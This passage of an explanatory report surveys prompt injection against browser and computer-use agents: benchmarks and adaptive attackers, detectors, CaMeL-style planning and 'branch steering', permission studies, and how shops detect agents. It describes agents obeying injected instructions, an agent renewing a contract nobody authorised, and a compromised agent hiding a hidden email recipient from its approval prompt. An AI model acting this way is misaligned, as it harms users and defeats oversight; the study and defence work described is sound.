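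Agents in the study often started on the attacker's goal but seldom finished it. According to *When Bots Take the Bait*, WASP found success rates of 16% to 86%, but that range counts hijackings, and the end-to-end rates were much lower. The difference between the two can be written as

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{start})$$

Suppose an agent starts to carry out 40% of attacks and finishes a tenth of those, so attackers succeed 4% of the time. If a newer model is just as easy to hijack but finishes 80% of the attacks it starts, they succeed 32% of the time. The agents in WASP were not capable enough to do much damage, but the best scores on desktop tasks have since risen from about a third to well over four-fifths. A low rate of completed attacks in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a current agent is safe, unless the model has also become harder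 to hijack.

WASP uses injections written for the test, while BrowseSafe++ mostly uses ones from real websites. To build BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, began with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They used a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases to pick out about 1.15 million candidates. Three language models then voted twice on each candidate, and the researchers kept pages that got at least four of the six votes. Further checks left 32,187 pages with injections from live sites, and the researchers added 6,488 from an earlier version of the test.

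Each injection in the benchmark is kept word for word, but names, brands and other private details around it are replaced. Every page also has a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection, so a detector can't score well by learning, for example, that attacks tend to appear on forums. The benchmark probably leaves out some of the subtlest attacks, because it could include only injections that the classifier or the phrase list had flagged during collection.

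### Attacks that revise themselves

A fixed test tries each injection once, in the form in which the researchers found it, while a real attacker can see an attempt fail and change the wording. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that a system can resist a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts. Chen and colleagues built a program, BrowseSafe-Adapt, to measure the difference between how well a system resists fixed attacks and how well it resists adaptive ones.

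The program runs the agent in a closed test environment with invented messages, files and private data. It starts with the original injection, and a checker decides whether the agent has met the attacker's goal. After a failure, one language model reviews what the agent did and explains why the attack didn't work. Another uses that explanation to write a new version, which can change the injection's wording, formatting or position on the page but not the user's task. The program then resets the environment and tries again, for up to 64 attempts in all. It also records the strategies it has tried so that it doesn't spend every attempt refining the same one.

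The researchers ran this on 1,024 tasks against each of seven models:

| Model | Original injection | After revision | Revised, answer goals | Revised, state-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
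| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

An attacker with an answer goal wants to change what the agent tells the user, for example by making it recommend a different kettle. An attacker with a state-changing goal wants the agent to take an action with a lasting effect, such as sending a message. State-changing attacks usually do more damage, but Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted them much better than attacks with an answer goal.

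The fixed test would have predicted these results poorly. Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 did, but revised ones succeeded against it on 95% of tasks, compared with 31% for Sonnet 5.

Unlike a stranger on Reddit, BrowseSafe-Adapt can see how the agent responded and replay the same situation from the start. But an attacker could subscribe to the same product as her victims, rehearse on her own account and publish only the version that worked. It would succeed less often against victims, because she couldn't know exactly what each one would ask the agent to do. The study also tested models in the researchers' own environment, and a company's finished browser may have further protection around the model.

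### Training, labels and detectors

One way developers try to stop the model from obeying injected instructions is adversarial training, in which they show it many pages containing such instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This can make the model less likely to obey, but it still receives instructions and data in the same stream. An attacker can still look for wording unlike anything in the training examples.

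Another method marks the untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, which isolates outside content so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. It has the weakness described earlier, since nothing forces the model to act on the marking.

A detector is a separate model that checks a page for injections, ideally before the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues trained two small ones, called BrowseSafe-Guard, on their pairs of attacked and clean pages. For an attacked page $x^+$ and its clean twin $x^-$, training minimises

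$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1) + \mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Softplus}\bigl(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the detector's score for a page. The two BCE terms (binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error) penalise the detector for misjudging either page. The last term penalises it unless the attacked page scores higher than its twin by about a margin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Since the twins share everything but the injection, the detector can widen the difference only by responding to the injection.

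On page code, the small text detector caught about 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to look for injections, caught almost as many attacks but flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% of clean pages but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks. The detector was trained on pages from the same collection as the test, so its advantage may be smaller on other pages.

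Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains an injection and an agent reads 100,000 pages. The small detector would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,350 false alarms, or 14 for every attack it caught. Astra would raise over 14,000 false alarms. At that rate, an agent that reads seven pages to buy a kettle would trigger about one false alarm on average, and a customer who has to dismiss a warning every time she shops will probably stop reading the warnings.

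A model that can recognise an injection when asked to classify a page may still follow it while working on a task. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when classifying it. Khodayari and colleagues saw a few cases where a model warned about the malicious instruction and carried it out in the same answer.

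Developers also use automated red-teaming, in which a program attacks their own system to find weaknesses before outsiders do. One research system, *MUZZLE* (2026), found 44 distinct attacks on web agents, including three that crossed from one application to another, as Brave's did. Red-teaming protects users only if developers act on what it finds, for example by training the model or the detector on those attacks. Because none of these methods guarantees that the model won't obey injected instructions, developers also limit an agent's actions, keep its planning away from untrusted pages and ask the user to confirm important steps.

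### What developers report

Anthropic tested Claude's browser extension with and without safeguards, using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. The original safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. On this test, the improved safeguards lowered the success rate more than the newer model did. PYMNTS rounded the result to 1% and described it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

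Reported attack success rates were even lower by July 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, lists resistance to injection during coding, computer use and browser use among its largest safety gains. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful browser attacks across 129 scenarios.

Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a model with a failure rate of 2.3% would still get through all 129 about one time in twenty. But Anthropic selected the test, so the scenarios weren't a random sample, and an attacker may think of something they don't cover. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. The seven models in the BrowseSafe-Adapt study didn't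 include Opus 5, so the study doesn't contradict the zero result, but it does show that a low failure rate against fixed attacks can greatly understate a model's vulnerability.

The card compares models from different companies using a prompt injection test from the security firm Gray Swan, which isn't limited to browsers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported these results, including those for its competitors, although an outside firm made the test.

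A different test might also rank the models differently. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Some disagreement was likely because the benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, but a buyer shouldn't treat a good score on one of them as proof that a model is safe in general.

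### From one attempt to a hundred

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker doesn't have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$A_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p$ = 1% and $k$ = 100, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. At $p$ = 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test, it gives about 18% for the same $k$.

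Real attempts are seldom independent. Several of the published results include both a single-attempt rate and a rate after many attempts, so they can be compared with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* supplies the figures for that model:

| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
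| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe-Adapt | 2.1% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe-Adapt | 0.5% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

The formula predicts too many successes in most rows, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, an attack works every time on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate then stays at 1% even after a hundred attempts per task, because the extra attempts can't succeed on the other 99 tasks. Attempts with similar wording also add fewer successes than the formula predicts, since a model that ignored an instruction once will probably ignore a close copy.

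The last row shows the opposite pattern. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded more than twice as often as the formula predicts, because the attacking program used its earlier failures to make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The same program also learned during its attacks on Sonnet 5, but not enough to make up for the tasks on which the model resisted them. If a company publishes only a single-attempt rate, its customers can't tell which of these patterns applies.

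An attacker may also spread the attempts over many victims. Suppose 50,000 agents read the same planted review and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it. The expected number of successful attacks is 100, even if the attempts aren't independent. But if the agents all run on the same model and receive the page in the same form, they will tend to respond alike, so the actual number may be far from 100. Thousands of agents might obey one review and none might obey the next.

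## What an agent may do with a user's login

If an agent obeys an injected instruction, the harm it can do depends on what it is able to do at that moment. An agent working in the customer's own browser can usually do anything she can on the sites where she is logged in. Her login doesn't limit it to the task she gave it, such as buying a kettle.

### One cookie for every action

The browser sends the shop the same session cookie whether the agent clicks "Pay now" or saves a new delivery address. The shop therefore can't tell an agent that may only read orders from one that may also change the address.

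With a scoped token, it can:

| Action at the shop | Part of the errand? | With a session | With an order-only token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order one kettle | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read past orders | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Change the delivery address | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Close the account | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Order ten kettles | No | Allowed | Allowed, unless the token also limits quantity |

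The shop's server refuses these requests even if the agent obeys instructions in a malicious review. Some sites add a check, such as emailing a code before a sensitive change. That helps less when the agent can also open the customer's email. Brave's demonstration attack on Comet obtained a login code this way.

Ping Identity, which sells login systems, draws the same contrast in its documentation, *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)*. It adds that companies may let several screen agents share one account, which makes it hard to tell later which agent did what.

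Even a narrow credential can allow actions that the user didn't authorise. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials for a particular task, with separate approval for new commitments. If a shop doesn't offer such credentials, the customer and the agent's developer have to impose limits in the browser or the harness.

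### The confused deputy

Security researchers call the underlying fault the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write files in a protected directory. A user without that permission asked it to save output there under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. A browser agent is in the compiler's position when it reads a stranger's review, because it can open the customer's order history and the stranger can't.

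The same-origin policy, the browser rule that separates sites, doesn't prevent this, as the attack on Comet showed. The browser applies the rule to the code on a page according to the code's origin, which is roughly the first part of a web address, such as `https://shop.example`. An agent isn't code on a page, so it can read the order history in one tab, keep the text in the model's history, and type it into a reply box in another tab. The browser treats this like a person copying text by hand, which the policy wasn't meant to stop.

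In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) acknowledges on behalf of Chrome's security team that an attacker who takes control of an unrestricted agent can in effect bypass Site Isolation. Chrome uses Site Isolation to keep sites apart.

### A browser with fewer logins

The simplest remedy is to run the agent in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. If the agent follows an injected instruction to read the user's email, it reaches only a login page. This works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, because the browser has no session cookies for the agent to misuse.

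The drawback is that the agent can compare kettles but can't use the customer's saved address or card. She could sign in only to the shop, which would keep her email out of reach but still give the agent her whole shop account. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser. They found no way for users to set permission rules for that browser. Choosing where to sign in was probably the most important limit users could set on the agent.

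### Limits on which sites the agent can use

Google's design for Chrome applies site separation to the agent itself. For each task, a "gating function" selects the relevant origins and sorts them into read-only origins, where the agent may only read pages, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. The agent can pass information only to read-writable origins. For a customer comparing kettles, a review site might be read-only and the shop read-writable. Gmail would be in neither set, so an attack like the one on Comet should fail when the agent tries to open the inbox.

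The gating function receives no web content, so text on a page can't directly cause it to add a site. The browser can also hide embedded frames from unrelated origins, which would remove many outside adverts from the page content the model receives. Another check lets the agent open a web address the model wrote itself only if the address is already known to be public. Without this check, an attacker could get the agent to put private data into an address and open it.

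These controls don't limit what the agent does within the shop. Customer reviews often come from the shop's own origin, so a review could tell the agent to change the delivery address without involving another site. The version that Google had built by December 2025 was also simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set. Parker reports no attack success rates and expects to adjust the system to reduce friction. A customer who wants the cheapest kettle from any shop would probably notice that friction most, because the gating function has to approve each new shop.

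### Rules for each application

To limit an agent within a site, software has to distinguish one click from another. CSAgent, a system by Gong and colleagues, tries to do this with a file of rules for each application. The file lists the application's functions and the purposes for which a user might want each one. Harmless functions run freely, and dangerous ones, such as resetting the device, need the user's confirmation. A function between these extremes runs only under certain conditions. The entry for a kettle order might look like this:

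```text
function: place_order
purpose:  buy_named_product
rules:    product  = product in the user's request
          total   <= limit in the user's request
          address  = address in the user's request
```

CSAgent allows such a function $f$ for purpose $i$ only if every rule $r$ in the policy $P_f(i)$ holds for the current facts $c$:

$$\mathrm{allow}(f,i) \iff r(c)=\text{true for every } r \in P_f(i)$$

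When an agent clicks on a screen, the system finds the element at those coordinates and looks up the function that clicking it triggers. One language model writes the rules in advance, and another works out the purpose from the user's request. For example, a review can't raise a £40 limit, because the limit comes from the request.

On AgentDojo, a test of tool-calling agents, injections succeeded 47.18% of the time without protection and 1.97% with CSAgent. With CSAgent, they succeeded 0.11% of the time on a command-line test and 1.21% on AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps. Gong and colleagues' headline figure of 99.36% of attacks blocked is based on the geometric mean of the three success rates with CSAgent, whereas an ordinary average would give 98.9%.

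The phone result is weaker evidence about real attacks than the AgentDojo result. The researchers paired users' requests with mismatched actions and counted how many of those actions CSAgent blocked, without putting injections on a live screen.

CSAgent made tasks take an average of 6.83% longer, but 48% longer on AgentDojo. Task completion fell by an average of 9.33%, but by much more in some settings. In AgentDojo's tasks based on Slack, a workplace chat service, agents under attack completed 65% of their users' tasks without CSAgent and 18% with it. Many AgentDojo tasks depend on information from web pages or email, which CSAgent treats as untrusted. The researchers also ended a task at the first refusal, when a real product could have asked the user. A comparison system that wrote its rules during the task was slower on all three tests and let more attacks through.

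CSAgent is harder to use on websites because it needs an application's source code to write rules for its graphical interface, and a company that makes a shopping agent doesn't have the source code of every shop. Gong and colleagues used open-source Android apps and acknowledge that this requirement could hold back adoption. A shop could write the rules, but if it were willing to do that, it could also issue scoped tokens.

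### Planning before the agent reads the page

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, prevents page content from adding steps to the agent's plan. One model writes the whole plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. A second model reads the untrusted content and fills in missing values. An ordinary program then carries out the plan. If an injected instruction affects the second model's output, the plan still has no step for carrying out that instruction.

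CaMeL was built for agents that call tools, whose replies are fairly predictable. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to computer use, where the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. A simplified plan for the kettle might begin like this:

```python
if check("a cookie banner is visible"):
    click(find("the button that rejects cookies"))
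click(find("the search box"))
type_text("KT-1702")
press("enter")
click(find("the KT-1702 in the results"))
if check("the price is £40 or less"):
    click(find("Add to basket"))
```

`check` gets a yes-or-no answer from the screen-reading model, and `find` gets coordinates. The researchers' real plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for plans on AgentDojo. Many branches cover problems that may never occur. If the plan has no branch for an unexpected item in the basket, such as a toaster, the agent can't improvise a way to handle it.

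According to the paper, the protected agent keeps up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. That figure comes from an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, which completed 62 of 109 OSWorld tasks, but it counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent completed 31 tasks, or 28%. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to shopping, because repeated attempts could place duplicate orders. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

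An attacker can still manipulate an agent whose plan is fixed in advance. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, so that when the plan called for closing a cookie notice, the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site. They call this "branch steering", because the attacker can't add a step but can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes and where it clicks. Comparing the screen-reading model's answer with the page's code caught the fake notice in one kind of advert but missed it in another. A second model had trouble telling the fake notices from real ones.

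*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a related attack on the adapted system. The plan tells the agent to upvote a particular forum post. The attacker plants a fake moderator notice that gives the screen-reading model different coordinates, aiming to make the agent downvote another post. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan. In an online shop, a planted review could similarly give false coordinates for the "Add to basket" button.

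### Chrome's second opinion

Chrome's agent continues to read pages and revise its plan, so it keeps the flexibility that CaMeL gives up. Google added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Parker says was partly inspired by CaMeL. Before each action, the critic receives a description of the proposed action and checks whether that action serves the user's goal. If a review causes the first model to try to change the delivery address, the critic should veto the change as irrelevant to buying a kettle.

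The critic doesn't receive the page's unfiltered content, which shields it from direct injection but also gives it less information. If it receives only the agent's proposed click on "Pay now", its input may not include the toaster in the basket. Its judgement could be wrong, so it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee that no page can add a step.

Google combines the critic with a detector that checks pages for injections. It also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Parker does not say how many attacks get through all the layers together.

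### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps developers decide which of an agent's abilities to remove. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a single run:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

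An agent that buys a kettle through a customer's account has all three, because it reads strangers' reviews, can see her past orders and spends her money. Splitting the task between two agents could satisfy the rule. The first, in a browser without her logins, could read reviews and return only a product number. The second, starting with an empty history, could place the order through an API that returns no text written by strangers. On an ordinary website, though, the second agent would see the reviews again on the product page.

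Meta bases the rule on reasoning about how attacks work and presents no experiment to test it. To steal data, an attacker needs to get an instruction to the agent, reach private data and send it out, so blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft. The attacker might still influence which kettle the first agent recommends. Meta says the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or every lesser effect of injection.

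If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. Most purchases from a user's account on a website need all three. But Meta warns that a user may confirm a prompt blindly, in which case the supervision does nothing.

### How well people supervise

Agents already ask for approval often. Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial products relied at least partly on frequent prompts. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Chrome's agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it makes a purchase, sends a message or visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks.

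Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people judge such requests. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved or denied each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

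Some of the approvals were reasonable. Almost nine in ten of these participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers their approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to about 32%, but they still approved a third of the requests to read bank transactions.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". They saw about 11 prompts instead of the first group's 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about and blocked only about 40% of such actions overall. Yan assigned some of this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily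 make people more careful.

Habituation is the tendency to approve familiar prompts without reading them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research found it with consent dialogs. The paper's own sessions lasted about 20 minutes and Yan's about 11, too short to show what happens after months of shopping. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests that some people use automatic approval when prompts become tiresome. It examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. The reports don't show how common this is among users in general.

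### What the prompt should say

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An injection leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look correct, so only someone who knows what the file contains can see the problem.

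Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
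| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it was uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Participants also found the detailed prompts more demanding. Unsafe requests would be much rarer in real use than the one in two in the study, which could make people less watchful.

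When the agent is buying the kettle, the prompt "Complete your purchase?" gives the customer little to judge. The customer could see the mistake immediately in a prompt such as "Pay £64 for one KT-1702 kettle and one toaster. You asked for one kettle at £40 or less."

Even a detailed approval prompt fails if it describes the action falsely. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests a case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to the attacker's address and leaves this out when it asks for approval. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the request, but all refused when shown a card that separate software had generated from the actual email command, with both recipients listed. People might respond differently, but they can't object to a recipient that the prompt omits either.

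This solution is harder to apply to a screen. An email command has a field for each recipient, but a click at (812, 455) has no field for the amount it will spend. The harness would have to read the button's label and the total from the page before asking the customer to approve the click. It would also have to check both again after approval, in case the price has changed.

Whether the user sees a confirmation prompt can depend on the agent. Chrome checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list, but before purchases and messages its agent only "will try to pause". *SEAM* (2026) gives a reason not to leave the decision to pause entirely to the agent. It tested agents on tasks in which a fact about a person made a later action harmful. When asked directly for a judgement, agents that could reason before answering recommended stopping in 90–97% of the harmful tasks. But adding such a question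 during the task reduced harmful actions by only about 5 to 12 percentage points. The agents rarely recommended stopping if they had read the crucial fact several screens earlier.

Users may also want the agent to ask for confirmation before it reaches the final step. In a 48-person study in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. The kettle agent could ask about the toaster as soon as it opens the basket. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show that earlier prompts catch more mistakes.

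### What reaches the agent's provider

Confirmation can stop a payment but can't undo what the agent has already read, which matters for privacy even when no attacker is involved. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives everything in each screenshot. During the kettle purchase, this might include the customer's name, her home address, part of her card number and a message from a friend that pops up. OpenAI notes that even a harness running on the user's own device may send retrieved content to the model's provider.

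The CaMeL adaptation could reduce this exposure. The provider's model could write the plan from the user's request alone, and a smaller model on her own computer could read the screen. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, a small open model in that role completed 39 of 60 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 41, again counting the best of five attempts. The 60 tasks were chosen with the small model in mind, so the gap might be wider on other tasks.

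If a user gives the agent her password to type, the model receives it as text, even though the site shows only dots. Chrome's agent can instead ask her to approve a sign-in through Google's password manager, without giving the model direct access to the stored password. OpenAI similarly advises companies to keep long-lived credentials out of the model's input. Once signed in, the agent still has whatever access the session allows.

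Web addresses can also reveal search terms or the exact page that someone read. Two Comet users filed a proposed class action against Perplexity over this kind of data in a federal court in California on 27 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they allege that extensions bundled with Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, along with identifiers that could link the visits. They say this happened even after they had switched off the setting for access to browsing history, and when they hadn't opened the AI assistant.

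These are allegations, and the court hasn't ruled on them or certified a class. The complaint doesn't establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising, profiling or training AI models. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reported on 30 November that Perplexity didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, and the company hadn't filed a response in court by that date. According to its privacy notice, Perplexity records browsing history for users with a synced account, depending on their settings. IBTimes UK expects that the court may have to examine what the company told users the switch would do.

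## How platforms recognise and block agents

An online shop has to recognise agents before it can block them. When a browser requests a product page, the shop's server receives information about the visitor, and a script on the page can record what the visitor does next.

### What the shop can observe

Every request carries a declared browser name, called the user agent string. Some automated visitors identify themselves, as ClaudeBot does, but they don't have to. Many agents run in Chrome or a browser built on the same code, so they declare much the same name as millions of people's browsers. The server also sees the visitor's network address, which often indicates whether the visitor is using a home connection or a data centre. If a customer logs in, an online shop can compare the visit with the account's history, such as which devices she normally uses and how quickly she checks out.

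An agent's behaviour on a page can identify it more reliably than details of its browser and computer. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a purpose-built test website. The students moved the mouse continuously and typed at an uneven pace, while the agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked and several agents filled in a whole text field at once. A classifier trained to identify each visitor from typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour scored above 0.99 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With only browser and computer details, the score was about 0.82.

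*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that combines visitors' behaviour with the timing of their requests and technical details of the connection. On the researchers' own test site, it told six agents, human visitors and older kinds of crawler apart with 100% accuracy. It was less reliable early in a visit, with an F1 score only a little above 0.6 after the first three requests.

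A real shop would find it harder to identify agents. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task it hadn't seen in training, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of its errors confused one agent with another, which wouldn't matter to a shop that wants to block them all. But the classifier had been trained on all seven agents, while a shop would also have to recognise new ones, which appear every few months.

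### The customer's own laptop

An agent can run on its provider's servers or on the user's own computer, and the shop sees something different in each case:

| What the shop sees | Agent in a data centre | Agent in the customer's own browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The provider's or a cloud company's | Her home connection |
| Computer | A standard machine that many users' agents share | Her own laptop |
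| Session | Often a new login from an unfamiliar place | Her existing session |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | The agent's | The agent's, mixed with her own |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's cloud agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, a combination that few customers' computers would have. Anthropic's Chrome extension and two other local agents reported the details of the Mac they were running on, so the three could not be told apart by these details. A person using that Mac by hand could well have looked the same too. The study did not test this because the students used their own computers, which probably made people and agents easier to separate than they would be in practice.

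The researchers also switched on the free AI-bot blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The tools stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Cloudflare lists it as a bot that identifies itself. They also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents in the local browsers still finished their tasks. The result doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

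### Requests, puzzles and blocks

The mildest measure is robots.txt, a text file in which a site asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. The kettle shop's file might contain these lines:

```text
User-agent: ExampleShopper
Disallow: /checkout
```

The file is only a request, so the server still delivers the checkout page to a program that ignores the file or never reads it. Kang and colleagues cite several studies that found widespread violations by AI bots. They also cite a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block such bots, so for most sites the request may be the only measure.

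A site can also set a challenge meant for humans, usually called a CAPTCHA, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Current agents can solve some of these puzzles, so CAPTCHAs stop fewer programs than they did when software couldn't interpret photographs, but they still take customers just as long.

Blocking by network address works best against agents in data centres, though companies there often rent their addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that renting makes it hard to tell who is using an address, and that an address can carry a reputation from earlier use. If the agent runs on the customer's laptop, blocking its address blocks the customer's whole household. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so blocking it can block other customers too.

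When the customer is logged in, the shop can act on her account instead. It can show a warning, ask her to log in again, or suspend the account. These measures affect her even if the agent runs on her own laptop, but they can also do her the most harm if the shop is wrong.

On phones, the operating system can limit agents before they reach an app. Android has an accessibility permission that lets one app read other apps' screens and press their buttons, once the user has switched it on. The permission is meant for screen readers and similar tools, but agents can use it too. Google can restrict which apps receive it, and an app can hide sensitive screens from capture. An assistant that the phone's manufacturer builds into the system may not need the permission.

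### When a person looks like a program

Even an accurate detector will block many real customers on a busy site. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes on the students' sessions they kept for testing, but there were only about 109 of them. Like the test of Opus 5 on 129 browser attacks, which also found no failures, this one is too small to rule out an error rate of, say, 2%. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day would block 2,000 of them.

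People who use assistive software are probably at greater risk of being mistaken for agents. A blind customer with a screen reader usually moves around a page by keyboard, so the shop may record no mouse movement. Someone who dictates her address can fill in the field all at once. Both patterns resemble those of the agents in the study, and a detector trained on undergraduates may have had few such users in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that their students don't represent the full range of human behaviour.

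The remedies can also be harder on these customers. A screen reader can't describe the photographs in a visual puzzle without giving away the answer, and someone who is also deaf can't use the usual alternative, an audio puzzle. If a phone maker tightens the accessibility permission to keep out shopping agents, it may also disable an app that presses buttons for someone who can't hold the phone. Neither study measured how often these problems occur, so their scale is uncertain.

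### Signed requests

An agent that is willing to be recognised can identify itself in a way that others can't easily copy. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for this, which Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address that it controls, such as `https://agent.example`.
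2. The agent adds that web address, an expiry time and a signature made with the private key to each request.
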